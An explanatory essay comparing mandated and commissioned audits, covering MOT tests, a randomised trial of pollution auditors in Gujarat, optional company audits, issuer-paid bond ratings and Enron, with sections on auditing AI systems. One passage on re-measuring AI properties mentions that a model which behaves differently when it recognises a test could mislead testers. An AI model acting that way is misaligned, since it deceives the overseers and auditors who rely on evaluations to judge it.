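# Regulator-Mandated and Market-Commissioned Audits: Timing, Independence and Authority

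## What separates a mandated audit from a commissioned one

In an audit, someone outside an organisation or system examines it against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. The auditee is the organisation whose conduct or system the auditor examines. Auditors check company accounts, factory emissions, food suppliers, online platforms and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A mandated audit is one that a law, court or regulator requires, whoever carries it out and pays for it. A commissioned audit is one that the auditee, or a customer, investor or insurer, orders when no law requires it.

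The MOT, the yearly roadworthiness test for cars in Great Britain, is an everyday example of a mandated audit. Drivers can be fined up to £1,000 if their car has no valid certificate, according to the government's guidance, *Getting an MOT*. Product certification by Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American testing organisation, is a commissioned audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, cites UL as evidence that manufacturers will opt in and pay for testing if buyers avoid products without it.

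The international quality-management standard ISO 9000, reproduced in the European Union Agency for Railways' *Audit* entry, has a wider definition that includes first-party audits, in which an organisation examines itself. Its other categories are second-party audits, by customers or others with an interest in the organisation, and third-party audits, by certification bodies or government agencies. One practical reason to insist on an external auditor is credibility. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reports that the public and other outsiders do not find internal audits credible, partly because organisations run them in different ways and rarely publish the results. Yet *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on auditing AI systems as integrated wholes, found that most of the "audits" in its sample had no external, independent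 auditor, and that over half of the documents did not specify an auditor's role.

### Who requires the audit and who controls it

Calling an audit "mandated" specifies only who requires it. The law can let different parties choose the auditor, pay the auditor, receive the report and dismiss the auditor. The state requires the MOT, for example, but the motorist chooses, books and pays the test centre, so the centre's customer is the person whose car it may fail. *Getting an MOT* describes the state's role as approving the centres and limiting their prices, with a maximum of £54.85 for a car.

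Mandated and commissioned audits can both follow the auditee-pays model, in which the organisation under examination chooses and pays its own auditor. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, compared American audit schemes in finance, environmental protection, transport and health care, recording separately who selects and pays the auditor, whether auditors must rotate, what access they get and who may read the result. Every scheme in which the auditee selects and pays a third-party auditor also required accreditation, a higher body's formal recognition that the auditor is competent and impartial. Only a minority required rotation. Raji and colleagues conclude that if the auditee picks and pays the auditor, sets the scope and access, and faces few consequences afterwards, the audit may function no differently from a self-assessment.

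HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, is an example of a company that commissioned its own audit. It hired an outside consultancy, ORCAA, but controlled the audit's scope and handled all public communication of the findings. The auditors read documentation for a single assessment and did not independently test HireVue's data or models. Anyone who wanted to see the results had to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

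When a company pays for its own audit, a fee that stays the same whatever the auditor finds removes the crudest incentive to please the client. But Brundage and colleagues point out that the auditor may still expect future work, or continued access, to depend on a favourable report. Raji and colleagues cite a study that found drivers were significantly less likely to return to emissions-testing stations that had failed their cars, which fits this concern. They also cite the energy company Enron, which paid its auditor for consulting as well, and a two-year randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, in which environmental auditors reported more accurately when a common fund paid them.

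Insurers, a regulator's funding pool, an industry levy or an AI company's business customers could pay for audits instead. Brundage and colleagues list these options but recommend none, because there is little evidence yet on how well they work. Some need no mandate. For example, an insurer can commission an audit by choosing and paying an auditor before it writes a policy. That auditor may be less beholden to the auditee than a garage is to the motorist who pays it for an inspection.

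### What gives an audit its force

An audit's anchor is whatever gives it force. It has three parts: compulsion, which makes the auditee submit; criteria, the standards the auditor applies; and consequence, which follows from a bad result. Statute and regulation provide all three for the MOT. The owner must submit the car each year, and the centre tests it against minimum roadworthiness standards. A failure goes into a public database, and driving a car that failed on a "dangerous" fault can bring a fine of up to £2,500, three penalty points and a driving ban, according to *Getting an MOT*. The owner may appeal.

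Statute is only one common source of an audit's authority. A court can order an audit as part of a judgment or settlement, and a regulator can order one for a single company under powers it already holds. Refusing either order is itself an offence or a breach. Under a contract, the customer can demand an audit and withhold payment or leave if the other party refuses. An insurer can make an audit a condition of cover, and charge more or refuse cover without one. Brundage and colleagues describe a proposed underwriting standard under which insurers could offer better terms to businesses that build on audited AI models. A professional licence binds only the auditor. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), for instance, will not recognise an accountant who is not in good standing where he or she practises. Reputation is the weakest source of authority, since it depends on buyers or investors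 noticing the result and caring about it.

An audit usually draws its authority from several sources, and each source can be strong in some respects and weak in others. In AI audits, the criteria are commonly the weak part. Raji and colleagues contrast the question "Is there bias?", which gives an auditor almost nothing to measure against, with the question whether an advertising platform breaks the disparate-treatment provisions of the US Fair Housing Act. A law that compels an audit on the first question can produce a report that no one can use. A contract that names a test and a pass mark has less compulsion behind it but much clearer criteria. Consequences can also be missing, as when a statute requires a company to publish a report but not to fix the problems it describes.

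### Four kinds of time

Complaints that an audit regime is slow usually fail to distinguish between several delays. One is set-up time, the period between the decision to require or create a kind of audit and the first report under it. In that period, legislators pass rules, standards bodies write criteria, and auditors may then have to seek accreditation. Commissioned audits also take time to set up. Outside assessors of AI models mostly work under individually negotiated, confidential contracts, according to Brundage and colleagues, and each contract has to be negotiated before testing starts.

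The trigger is the event that starts an audit: a calendar date, a product release, an incident, or a call from the regulator. It affects what the auditor finds as well as when. An auditee that knows the date can prepare for it. Raji and colleagues cite a study of 205 English hospitals in which patients rated the wards cleaner during inspection periods. An audit triggered by an incident gives the auditee no advance notice, but it comes after the harm has happened.

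An audit's turnaround is the time from its start to its report. The report's shelf life is how long it stays accurate as the system changes, and no authority can set that by decree. An MOT certificate is legally valid for a year, but a car that passes in January can have worn-out brakes by March.

An AI audit often has the shortest shelf life of the four. Brundage and colleagues estimate that changes to a model, to the software around it or to users' behaviour can make a sound conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They propose matching the frequency of checks to the speed of change. A company's governance and safety culture would get a deep review once or twice a year, a new release or serious incident would trigger its own review, and automated monitoring would cover the live system. Each certificate would name the model version and safety settings it rests on, and would lapse or drop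 in level when these changed materially. They concede that there is no agreed threshold for a material change.

An audit regime can therefore be slow by one measure and quick by another. Creating the MOT required legislation, but a garage completes each test in one appointment. A company can commission a test of an AI model within weeks of deciding to, but the report may be out of date soon after it arrives.

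### Independence in fact, in appearance and by degree

Accountants have the oldest working definition of independence. The 2021 text of the SEC's rule on auditors requires them to be independent of their clients "both in fact and in appearance". Independence in fact means that the auditor is objective and unbiased. Outsiders can generally judge a state of mind only from external facts, the SEC explained, so the rule adds a test of appearance. An auditor fails it if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that the auditor could not judge impartially. The SEC looks first at whether a relationship gives auditor and client a shared or conflicting interest, has auditors checking their own work, makes them act as the client's managers or employees, or makes them its advocates. The SEC noted in later amendments that appearance matters in its own right because investors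 have less confidence in an audit when they doubt the auditor's independence.

Both tests give a yes-or-no answer, and both concern people and money. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, September 2026) instead proposes grading independence. The proposal is for agentic AI, meaning systems that plan, use software tools and act with little supervision. These systems now conduct audits as well as undergo them. Each audit gets three scores from 0 to 3, for who controls the auditor, how much technology the auditor's AI shares with the auditee's (the "substrate"), and how hard the evidence would be to falsify.

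| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the two AI systems share | What the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | Model family and version, prompts, safeguards, tools and hosting | The system's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | Tools, safeguards or hosting, with a different model version | Logs that the provider could alter |
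| 2 | A separate organisation that the auditee engages and pays | At most a cloud host | Signed records in a log that outsiders witness |
| 3 | An auditor whom a regulator, insurer or other third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No AI component, and the auditor has its own route to the data | Records from secure hardware or with a cryptographic proof, which even the provider cannot fabricate unnoticed |

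The overall grade is the lowest of the three scores, because anyone seeking an undeserved pass will exploit the weakest point. A regulator-appointed auditor scores 3 in the first column, but the overall grade is 0 if that auditor runs the auditee's own model on the auditee's self-reported logs.

The case for the middle column is statistical. If *n* reviewers tend to miss the same faults, with correlation *ρ* between their misses, they are equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent reviewers. At a correlation of 0.5, a panel of any size is equivalent to at most two. Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the formula to an earlier finding that nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to about two independent judges, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.44. Those judges were scoring generated text, so the figure may not apply to audits.

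Ghanem and Al-Bander also model how often an audit would find and report a fault that the auditee had missed. In the model, an outside firm that uses the auditee's model family on tamper-evident records catches 8.9 per cent of the kind of fault it handles worst, while an internal team with unrelated technology and stronger records catches 51.6 per cent. They chose the inputs rather than measuring them, and say that nobody should quote the results as detection rates for a real system. Because they assume that a firm paid by the auditee reports 90 per cent of the faults it finds and that a third party's appointee reports all of them, the model cannot show how much the payer matters. The single overall grade is coarse, since audits graded 1 catch anywhere from zero to 51.6 per cent in the model. The three separate scores are more informative, and Ghanem and Al-Bander want them published for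 every audit.

Outside AI, only the proposal's questions of control and evidence apply, because a human inspector who repeats a check by hand shares no software with the auditee. Those two questions apply to a factory chimney or a set of accounts as much as to a chatbot. Most existing rules on independence, including the international standard for bodies that certify AI management systems, address only control.

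### Two claims about mandated audits

One claim in the debate over whether to require AI audits is that mandated audits are slower. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) write in *Public vs Private Bodies* that public bodies and the auditors they appoint may be less efficient and flexible than private ones, and they count delay as part of inefficiency. Brundage and colleagues argue that most governments struggle to hire enough experts, adapt to new kinds of model and keep pace with private developers.

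The other claim is that mandated audits are more independent. AI assessors who work by invitation need the developer's goodwill to get access to its next model. Brundage and colleagues count mandatory audits among the safeguards that partly relieve this pressure in other industries. In *Required Evaluations* (2024), NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, favoured requiring independent evaluations where the risk warrants them, as a check on false claims. One respondent to its consultation wrote that market incentives, if they have any effect, probably favour lax audits. Industry groups replied that a requirement was premature because accepted standards for testing AI did not yet exist.

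Much of this argument is about public and private auditors, a different distinction from that between mandated and commissioned audits. Private garages, for example, carry out mandated car tests. Stein and colleagues compared nine audit regimes for high-risk industries by asking which auditors suited which conditions, but they did not measure how well any of the regimes worked. Testing either claim requires cases with records of the requirement, the payer and the dates.

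## Pollution audits in Gujarat: one mandate, two ways of hiring the auditor

Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. In 2009 and 2010, economists working with the state's regulator ran the randomised trial that Raji and colleagues cite, which changed how some of these factories got their auditors but not the legal requirement. Because every factory in the trial was under the same mandate, the results show how much the hiring, payment and checking of auditors matter on their own.

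### The court's scheme

The High Court of Gujarat ordered the audits because it believed government inspections had failed to enforce pollution limits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the scheme, the first of its kind in India. Engineering colleges audit the plants with the highest pollution potential. Private firms audit the next tier, where the trial took place. An auditor visits each plant for about a day in each of three seasons and samples its air emissions and waste water. The report goes to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board by 15 February of the following year, so the regulator may not see a reading from the first visit until many months later.

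The scheme's safeguards were strict on paper and included both accreditation and rotation of auditors. Each four-person audit team needed a certificate from the Board, which had to be renewed every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could keep the same client for no more than three years in a row. The Board could decertify an auditor for inaccurate reports and void its reports on other plants. A plant risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity if it filed no audit, and closure or a fine if its audit showed a breach.

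But the plant chose the auditor and agreed a price with them. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (roughly $200 to $300). Plants that stayed under the old system during the trial reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average. Three visits with proper laboratory tests would have cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample. Duflo and colleagues infer that auditors often skipped some measurements and made up the readings. An auditor with a reputation for leniency could expect more clients.

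The Board thought the reports too inaccurate to use for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality. About three in ten plants in the sample filed no report in a given year, usually claiming to be exempt. Manufacturers went to court to have the audits abolished, arguing that the Board never acted on them. The High Court ruled against the manufacturers in 2010. According to a Harvard Kennedy School teaching case (2016), it also ordered the Board to use the data and not let it "collect dust in the archives of the office".

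### How the trial worked

In the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities, 473 plants were eligible for an audit by a private firm. Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned about half of them to a treatment group. The other plants, the control group, kept hiring and paying their own auditors.

Each plant in the treatment group had to use an auditor whom the researchers chose at random from the certified firms that had volunteered. The plant could not dismiss an auditor to get a better report. The researchers had raised a central pool of money for the study, which paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year, enough to cover the average cost of an honest audit and leave a small profit.

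Staff from engineering colleges then re-measured a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places by the same methods. The colleges never audited this tier of plants, so they were not competing with the auditors for work. Auditors knew how likely a re-measurement was but not when it would happen.

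In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors according to their accuracy. For each pollutant they calculated

error = (auditor's reading − re-measured reading) / standard deviation of the re-measured readings

and averaged the errors separately for six water pollutants and three air pollutants. The mean of those two averages was the auditor's score, with zero for a perfect match. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average fee stayed at 45,000 rupees, so the scheme changed who earned more without raising the total bill.

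Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured a sample of control plants. The researchers did not pass these results to the Board or use them to set anyone's pay. About six months after the last audits, they surveyed pollution at the plants in both groups, including those that had never filed a report.

### What the auditors reported and what the plants emitted

The misreporting was easiest to see for suspended particulate matter, the soot and dust in chimney smoke, which has a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that 93 per cent of control plants met the limit, and placed 73 per cent between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. When the colleges re-measured, only 19 per cent fell in that band and 59 per cent were over the limit. Auditors had apparently picked numbers that would pass without looking suspiciously good. Some clean plants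 also got readings just under the limit, perhaps because it was cheaper to make up a figure than to document a very low one.

Across all pollutants, about 56 per cent of re-measured readings at control plants were within the limits. Auditors reported compliance 29 percentage points more often, hence the finding that they falsely passed 29 per cent of readings. The control sample was not fully random, because the researchers gave priority to plants whose auditors also worked in the treatment group. The figure is therefore more reliable as evidence that misreporting was widespread than as a precise estimate of its rate across the state.

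In the treatment group, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent, but did not disappear. Auditors still reported that 39 per cent of treatment plants were just under the particulate limit, while re-measurement found 14 per cent in that range.

Plants in the treatment group also polluted less, with average emissions 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the control group. The drop was mostly in water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty control plants account for part of the average effect. When the researchers capped the top 1 per cent of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had evidence that the extreme readings were genuine.

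The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made almost all the cuts and most of those plants stayed over the limit. The Board's penalties help explain this. The Board threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where its own inspectors found a plant above ten times the limit, but in less than 10 per cent of cases where they found one at up to one and a half times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest auditor.

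A parallel trial supports the view that consequences matter. It raised government inspections from about two to about four a year per plant. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a separate report by the same economists for one of the study's funders, gives preliminary results showing that the extra visits led to more citations but no significant fall in pollution. The economists attribute this to the several steps that still separated an inspection from a penalty.

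### The same auditors under both systems

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each of these firms' reports on treatment plants with its own reports on control plants. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when the plant had not hired it, compared with a gap of 15 points across all firms. This suggests that the gap did not arise simply because the treatment, which paid more than most control plants did, attracted better auditors.

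The firms evidently knew how to measure pollution and did so more faithfully when the job rewarded it. Differences in the firms' honesty or skill cannot explain this result, nor can the extra income, which a firm could have spent on better equipment for all its clients, or a general tendency to behave well during a study. However, when the researchers compared each firm's readings directly with the re-measurements, which accounts for real differences in pollution between plants, the estimate was smaller and no longer statistically significant (p = 0.12). This test used far fewer readings.

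The trial cannot show which of the four changes caused the effects, because every treatment plant got all four. Accuracy pay may have contributed, since reported pollution in the treatment group jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when that pay began. But the researchers did not randomise the timing, so something else that changed that year could also have contributed. Re-measurement may have mattered too, since audit firms that had recently had a reading re-measured also reported more accurately at control plants, perhaps because they began to expect checks there.

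Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor on a higher fee could simply keep the money if nobody checked the work. Re-measurement would be a weak deterrent if a reputation for leniency still brought in clients, and random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the tests. The argument is plausible, and it implies that a government that adopts only one or two of the changes cannot count on getting the trial's results. The trial also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the colleges might have started to collude with the auditors they checked.

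### Which AI properties a second tester could re-measure

The method worked in Gujarat because a second person could take the same reading. The outlet pipe was still there ten days later, there were agreed units and methods for measuring the pollutants, and the researchers could estimate how much readings normally vary. Some properties of AI systems meet these conditions. If a developer keeps an unchanged copy of a model, a second tester can give it the same questions and compare how often it answers correctly or refuses dangerous requests. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so the testers would need to compare rates over many runs. For a hiring tool, anyone with the stored applications and scores can recalculate how often it selected men and women.

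The check is in one way easier for a model on public sale than for a factory, because a tester can open an ordinary account and test the model without the developer's knowledge. This does not work for an unreleased model.

Other properties are much harder to re-measure. The measured risk that a model could help someone build a weapon depends partly on the tester's skill at getting that help out of it, so if two teams get different results, one may just be less skilled. Two honest experts can disagree about a company's safety culture. With a live service, a mismatch is weak evidence about the auditor unless both tests used the same version and settings. A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test could mislead both testers. Gujarat's plants knew the audit dates and could run their filters harder on those days, but they did not know when the colleges would come.

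Random assignment and central payment have no such technical requirements. A regulator could use them as readily for reviews of safety culture as for tests of chimney emissions. But without re-measurement, it would have no direct way to tell whether the reports had become more truthful, or to pay auditors for accuracy.

### Reform in Gujarat

3ie, a non-profit organisation that helped to fund the trial, reports that Gujarat's Board approved changes to its scheme in 2012. The new guidelines came only on 23 January 2015. They provide for random assignment, a predetermined fee and re-checks by academic auditors. Software has assigned auditors since March 2015, and neither the Board nor the auditors have any say in who audits which plant, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research centre that ran the trial with the Board. The Board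 was still allotting auditors at random in 2020, according to Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020).

Under the reform, plants pay a fixed cost for their audits, whereas research funds paid for them in the trial. The economists' recommendations to the Board included random assignment, re-measurement and a fixed payment structure, but not the accuracy bonus.

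Evidence on the reformed scheme is less encouraging than the trial's results. In May 2022 the Comptroller and Auditor General of India published a review of air pollution control in Gujarat. Its chapter *Other important issues* covers audit reports on 26 large industrial units from 2017 to 2019. The air readings in these reports did not match those of the Board's inspectors or of the continuous monitors on some chimneys. Only six of the reports calculated total emissions, and five of those six got the figure wrong because the auditors had not converted the units of measurement. The Board had not taken up the missing figures with the auditors, and it did not publish the reports. The Comptroller concluded that this defeated "the very purpose" of the scheme. The state government replied that its limits apply to concentrations, not total emissions, and that it would consider publishing the reports.

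The mismatched readings suggest that random assignment cannot make up for a regulator that does not follow up. They do not prove that auditors lied, since emissions vary from day to day, and 26 reports on large units are weak evidence about the small and medium-sized plants in the trial. The Board had little capacity to follow up. Between 2008 and 2020 the cumulative number of consents it had granted to plants and health facilities rose from 21,010 to 73,527, while in 2018 the state abolished 223 of its posts, leaving 505.

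### From one state to national rules

Odisha, a state in eastern India, kept the separation between plant and auditor that Gujarat's reform loosened. Under an order of the Odisha State Pollution Control Board (2017), the board picks auditors at random and pays them, and each plant pays the board a set yearly fee, which is 25,000 rupees for the larger plants in the scheme. The order covers a middle category of polluters and exempts them from routine inspection if they file the audit. In Gujarat, plants are audited in addition to being inspected.

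India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national Environment Audit Rules, dated 29 August 2025. Rule 13 requires auditors to be assigned to projects at random. Yet two other clauses refer to audits assigned by the "project proponent" (the company behind the project), and the rules do not explain how this fits with random assignment. Who assigns the audit matters because the rules give auditors a right to enter premises and take samples only when a government body has assigned it.

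The rules leave the fee and the method of payment to later guidelines, so they do not settle whether the company will pay its auditor directly. They bar auditors from examining companies in which they have a financial interest or for which they prepared the environmental impact assessment. A new agency must monitor auditors' performance, but the rules do not require random re-measurement. If an auditor and a government official disagree, the official's report prevails, with written reasons and a senior officer's approval. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a legal commentary from Law and Other Things, argues that gaps in transparency and in the allocation of authority could undermine auditors' credibility.

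The national scheme has also been slow to start. The ministry published its draft in early 2024 but did not designate an agency to certify and register auditors until 18 March 2026. It gave the role to the National Productivity Council, a government body, for five years, according to the Council's *About Environment Audit Designated Agency*. On 5 June 2026 the environment minister, Bhupender Yadav, said that audits were now mandatory for companies with environmental permission, the news agency ANI reported in *Third-Party Audits Mandated to Curb Illegal Mining* (2026). In a notice ten days earlier, the Council had told prospective auditors that application forms would be "available soon". The rules set no filing date or audit frequency.

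## Company accounts and bond ratings: changing the requirement, changing the payer

The Gujarat trial changed how factories hired their auditors without changing the legal requirement for an audit. In Britain, by contrast, the requirement has changed. Since 1994 the country has exempted more and more private companies from having their accounts audited, but a company that still wants an audit chooses and pays its auditor as before. American bond ratings offer a test of the payer's influence. In 1974 Standard & Poor's (S&P), one of the main rating agencies, switched from charging investors for its ratings to charging the companies it rated, although no law required it to.

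### Britain makes the audit optional

A company's auditor checks its accounts against accounting rules and gives an opinion on whether they present the business fairly. The audit is yearly, and a British private company has nine months after its year-end to file its accounts. In 1994 the government exempted companies with a turnover of up to £90,000 from the audit requirement. It raised the limit to £1 million in 2000 and to £5.6 million in 2004. Some of the newly exempt companies continued to commission audits after the mandate no longer applied to them.

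An audit assures a lender that someone has checked the company's figures. If the audit was optional, the lender can also learn from the company's decision to have one. Lennox and Pittman (2011), in *Voluntary audits versus mandatory audits*, separated the two effects by studying British private companies that were audited both before and after audits became optional for them. Their credit ratings rose after the change, although lenders had the same assurance as before, because the companies had now shown that they wanted an audit. Ratings fell for companies that dropped the audit, but that fall reflects both the bad signal and the loss of assurance.

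The signal works by sorting companies. In an invented example, 20 of 100 companies are poor risks. If the law makes all 100 buy an audit, knowing that a company has one leaves a lender's estimate of the risk at 20 per cent. If the audit is optional, and 60 of the 80 sound companies keep it but only 5 of the poor risks do, poor risks make up about 8 per cent of the companies with an audit and 43 per cent of those without. ISCA's *Voluntary Versus Mandatory audits*, an article from Singapore's professional body for accountants, calls the suppression of this information the more subtle argument against a universal requirement.

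*Real effects of the audit choice* (Kausar, Shroff and White, 2016) found that companies whose lenders could see that they had chosen an audit went on to borrow more, invest more and perform better. The effects were stronger for companies short of finance and weaker for those with other ways to ease their dealings with lenders, as one would expect if the visible choice of an audit made borrowing easier.

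But companies do not choose audits at random. *The Demand for Audit in Private Firms* (2013) reports that British companies were more likely to buy an audit if they wanted to raise capital, so some of those that borrowed more may have planned to do so anyway. Riskier companies were also more likely to buy one, which weakens the case for treating an audit as a sign of a safe borrower. In some cases the bank may have required the audit.

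### What a universal requirement secures

A signal does little for people who deal with companies that drop out of auditing. A small supplier or an employee may never look up a credit rating and has no power to order an audit. Under a universal requirement, they get audited accounts from every company, including one that would have skipped the audit in a year when it had something to hide.

Sweden made audits optional for its smallest companies in 2010. *Does an audit mandate reduce fraud* used data from before and after the change and found no support for the idea that the mandate had reduced fraud. For very small companies, at least, the case for a mandate therefore has to rest on something other than fraud prevention. Auditors' resignations became a more useful warning once audits were optional, because they were more closely associated with accounting fraud.

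Exempting some companies can also affect auditors' independence from the rest. *What does voluntary auditing imply for small private firms' practices?*, from Misum, a research centre at the Stockholm School of Economics, describes how the Swedish reform shifted bargaining power between auditors and clients. Exempt clients can threaten to go without an audit as well as to switch auditors. In the United States, *Contagious Deregulation* examined a reform that ended compulsory audits for recipients of smaller federal grants. Auditors more exposed to losing business became more lenient with their remaining clients, including those still required to have an audit. The study compared the same clients over time, so a change in the mix of clients does not explain the leniency.

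A mandate also imposes costs where investors may not want the reporting it requires. Gaver, Mason and Utke (2025), in *Does Accounting Matter for Capital Formation?*, studied private-equity funds, whose investors can negotiate for the reporting they want, and concluded that compulsory reporting would burden funds unlikely to benefit from it. That argument is strong for sophisticated investors with a contract but much weaker for outsiders without one.

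### Standard & Poor's starts charging the companies it rates

A bond rating is an agency's opinion, under its own criteria, of how likely a borrower is to repay. It resembles an audit, but it is a forecast, so nobody can check it by repeating the measurement ten days later, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. John Moody published the first ratings in 1909, in a book he sold to readers. No regulation referred to them, yet *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2024) found that they moved bond yields. They had this effect because investors believed they were informative.

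Moody's began charging issuers, the companies that sell the bonds, in 1970. S&P followed in July 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used the gap of four years as a natural experiment. They took corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978 and compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bond:

effect of the switch = (S&P's rating − Moody's rating, after July 1974) − (S&P's rating − Moody's rating, before July 1974)

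While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's. Once S&P charged issuers too, its ratings rose until the gap disappeared. Comparing the two agencies cancels out anything that changed both their ratings equally, such as a recession.

The average rise was about 20 per cent of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a whole category. It cut the issuer's interest cost by roughly 10 basis points, or a tenth of a percentage point. Jiang and colleagues put the saving at $51,000 a year in 1974, equivalent to more than $222,000 in 2010. Ratings rose only where S&P had more reason to please the issuer, because S&P could expect a higher fee or because the issuer had weaker credit and stood to gain more from a better rating.

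A rival study, *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014), presents evidence that ratings rose without getting worse. The more optimistic ratings from agencies paid by issuers predicted higher future profits, and these agencies became relatively more accurate and timely at predicting default. This may be because an agency with a contract learns things from the issuer that an outsider would not.

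Both explanations may be partly right. Better information alone does not easily explain why ratings rose only for the bonds with the greatest conflicts of interest. However, weaker borrowers may also have the most private information to share, so that pattern does not prove bias. In the Gujarat trial, auditors paid by the auditee reported demonstrably false readings. The evidence from the 1970s points less clearly to bias, since an agency could be both closer to the client and better informed.

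### How issuers shop for a rating

An issuer that chooses its rating agency can compare opinions before it buys one. Typically this takes five steps:

1. The issuer, often through its investment bank, shows a planned bond to several agencies or runs it through the rating models they publish.
2. The agencies indicate what rating they would give.
3. The issuer may redesign the bond until it just qualifies for a higher grade.
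4. It hires the agency, or the two agencies, with the most favourable view. The others earn little or nothing from the deal.
5. Investors see the ratings that the issuer bought and may never learn of the less favourable ones.

This inflates published ratings even if every agency is honest. If three agencies make independent, normally distributed errors that average zero, the most generous of the three opinions will be too high by about 0.85 standard deviations on average. The bias is larger for complicated bonds, because agencies disagree more about them.

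Agencies then have a reason to be generous themselves. In 2010 Moody's and Fitch recalibrated their ratings of bonds from American states and cities, raising many of them. *Do rating agencies benefit* found that both agencies gained market share and collected larger fees. Similarly, a research summary in the journal Review of Finance reports that agencies gave the most optimistic ratings to whichever kind of bond earned them the most. In 2005 they earned 2.5 times as much from structured finance (bonds built from pools of mortgages and other loans) as from corporate bonds, but by 2009 corporate bonds earned them more.

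Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that ratings shopping inflates ratings but disputes that removing the issuer's power to choose and pay the agency would by itself make them more accurate. One difficulty is that investors do not always want strict ratings. A fund manager who may buy only highly rated bonds has more to choose from, and can earn more interest, if the agencies are generous.

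### Regulators give private ratings legal force

American regulators created many such restrictions. In 1936 the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, barred them from buying bonds that recognised rating manuals classed as speculative. In 1975 the SEC let brokers hold less capital against bonds with good ratings from agencies it recognised. Rules for insurers, money-market funds and banks in many countries later used ratings in similar ways.

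These rules gave commissioned ratings legal consequences. An issuer could still sell a bond without a rating, but many institutions could not buy it, or had to set aside more capital if they did. A downgrade could force them to sell. The agencies still set their own criteria, and the issuer usually still chose and paid the agency. Regulators had therefore increased the need for ratings without making them more independent. They had also weakened the market's check on bad ratings, because an investor might now need a high rating to meet legal requirements even without believing it.

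In 2007 and 2008 many mortgage bonds with the highest ratings collapsed. Congress responded with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which required federal agencies to replace the ratings in their rules with other standards of creditworthiness. The SEC took several years to do so for brokers and money-market funds. American bank regulators also dropped ratings from their capital rules, but the international standards that many other countries follow still use them. Many private investment contracts, which the Act did not cover, also still use ratings.

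Congress also tried to make rating agencies more accountable. Dodd-Frank repealed a rule that had protected them from liability as experts when an issuer included their ratings in its offering documents. The agencies responded by refusing to let issuers include the ratings. Because SEC rules required ratings in the documents for some asset-backed bonds, sales of those bonds stalled within days. In July 2010 the SEC said it would not act against issuers that left the ratings out, which let the agencies avoid the new liability while the market continued to rely on their opinions.

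### Enron and the limits of a legal requirement

US law has required listed companies to have independent audits since the 1930s. Enron's auditor was Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work, so Andersen risked losing more than the audit fee if it disputed the accounts. Andersen approved accounts that left large debts in partnerships outside Enron's books. In November 2001 Enron cut its reported profits since 1997 by nearly $600 million, and it filed for bankruptcy the next month.

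Andersen staff had shredded Enron documents, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen had lost its clients. Oxera's *Competition and choice in the UK audit market* notes that Andersen's dissolution reduced the number of large firms from five to four: Deloitte, Ernst & Young (EY), KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC). A regulator that put another of these "Big Four" out of business would leave large companies with very little choice of auditor, which makes the harshest penalty hard to use.

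The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in July 2002, bars auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit and requires the partner in charge of an audit to step aside after five years. A committee of directors who are independent of management must hire, pay and oversee the auditor. The audited company still provides the money, though, and can keep the same audit firm indefinitely.

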